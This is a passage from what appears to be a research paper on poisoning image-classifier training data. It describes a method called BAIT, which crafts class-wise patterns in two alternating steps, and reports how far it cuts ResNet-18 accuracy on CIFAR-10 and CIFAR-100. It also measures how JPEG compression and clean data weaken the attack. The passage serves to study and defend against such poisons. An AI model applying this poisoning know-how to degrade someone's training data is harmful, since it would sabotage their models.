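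Li and colleagues' own poison, BAIT, comes closest to a hypocritical one. It uses one pattern δₖ for each class k and repeats two steps:

1. Train the crafting model on images that carry the pattern of their own class, with their correct labels.
2. Put the pattern of class k on images of other classes, and adjust the pattern to lower L(θ, x + δₖ, k).

In the last step, the poisoner adds each pattern to images of its own class. The class-wise hypocritical poison has almost the same objective as step 2, since its patterns also push images of any class toward k. The main difference is that BAIT keeps training the crafting model. BAIT left an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 with 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also worked with a crafting model that started from random weights, leaving 22.83% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 20.77% when the crafting model was pretrained.

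A class-wise hypocritical poison might therefore remain partly effective against pretrained victims. The per-image version can do less harm, because even a victim trained from random weights reaches about 70% accuracy.

Compression and clean data also weaken BAIT. JPEG compression at quality 20 raised accuracy only to 27.48%, but quality 10 raised it to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% for equally compressed clean images. When 10% of the training images were clean, a pretrained network trained on those images alone reached 67.57% accuracy. Adding the other 90% with BAIT patterns raised this to 71.88%, and adding them with error-minimizing noise instead raised it to 77.28%.
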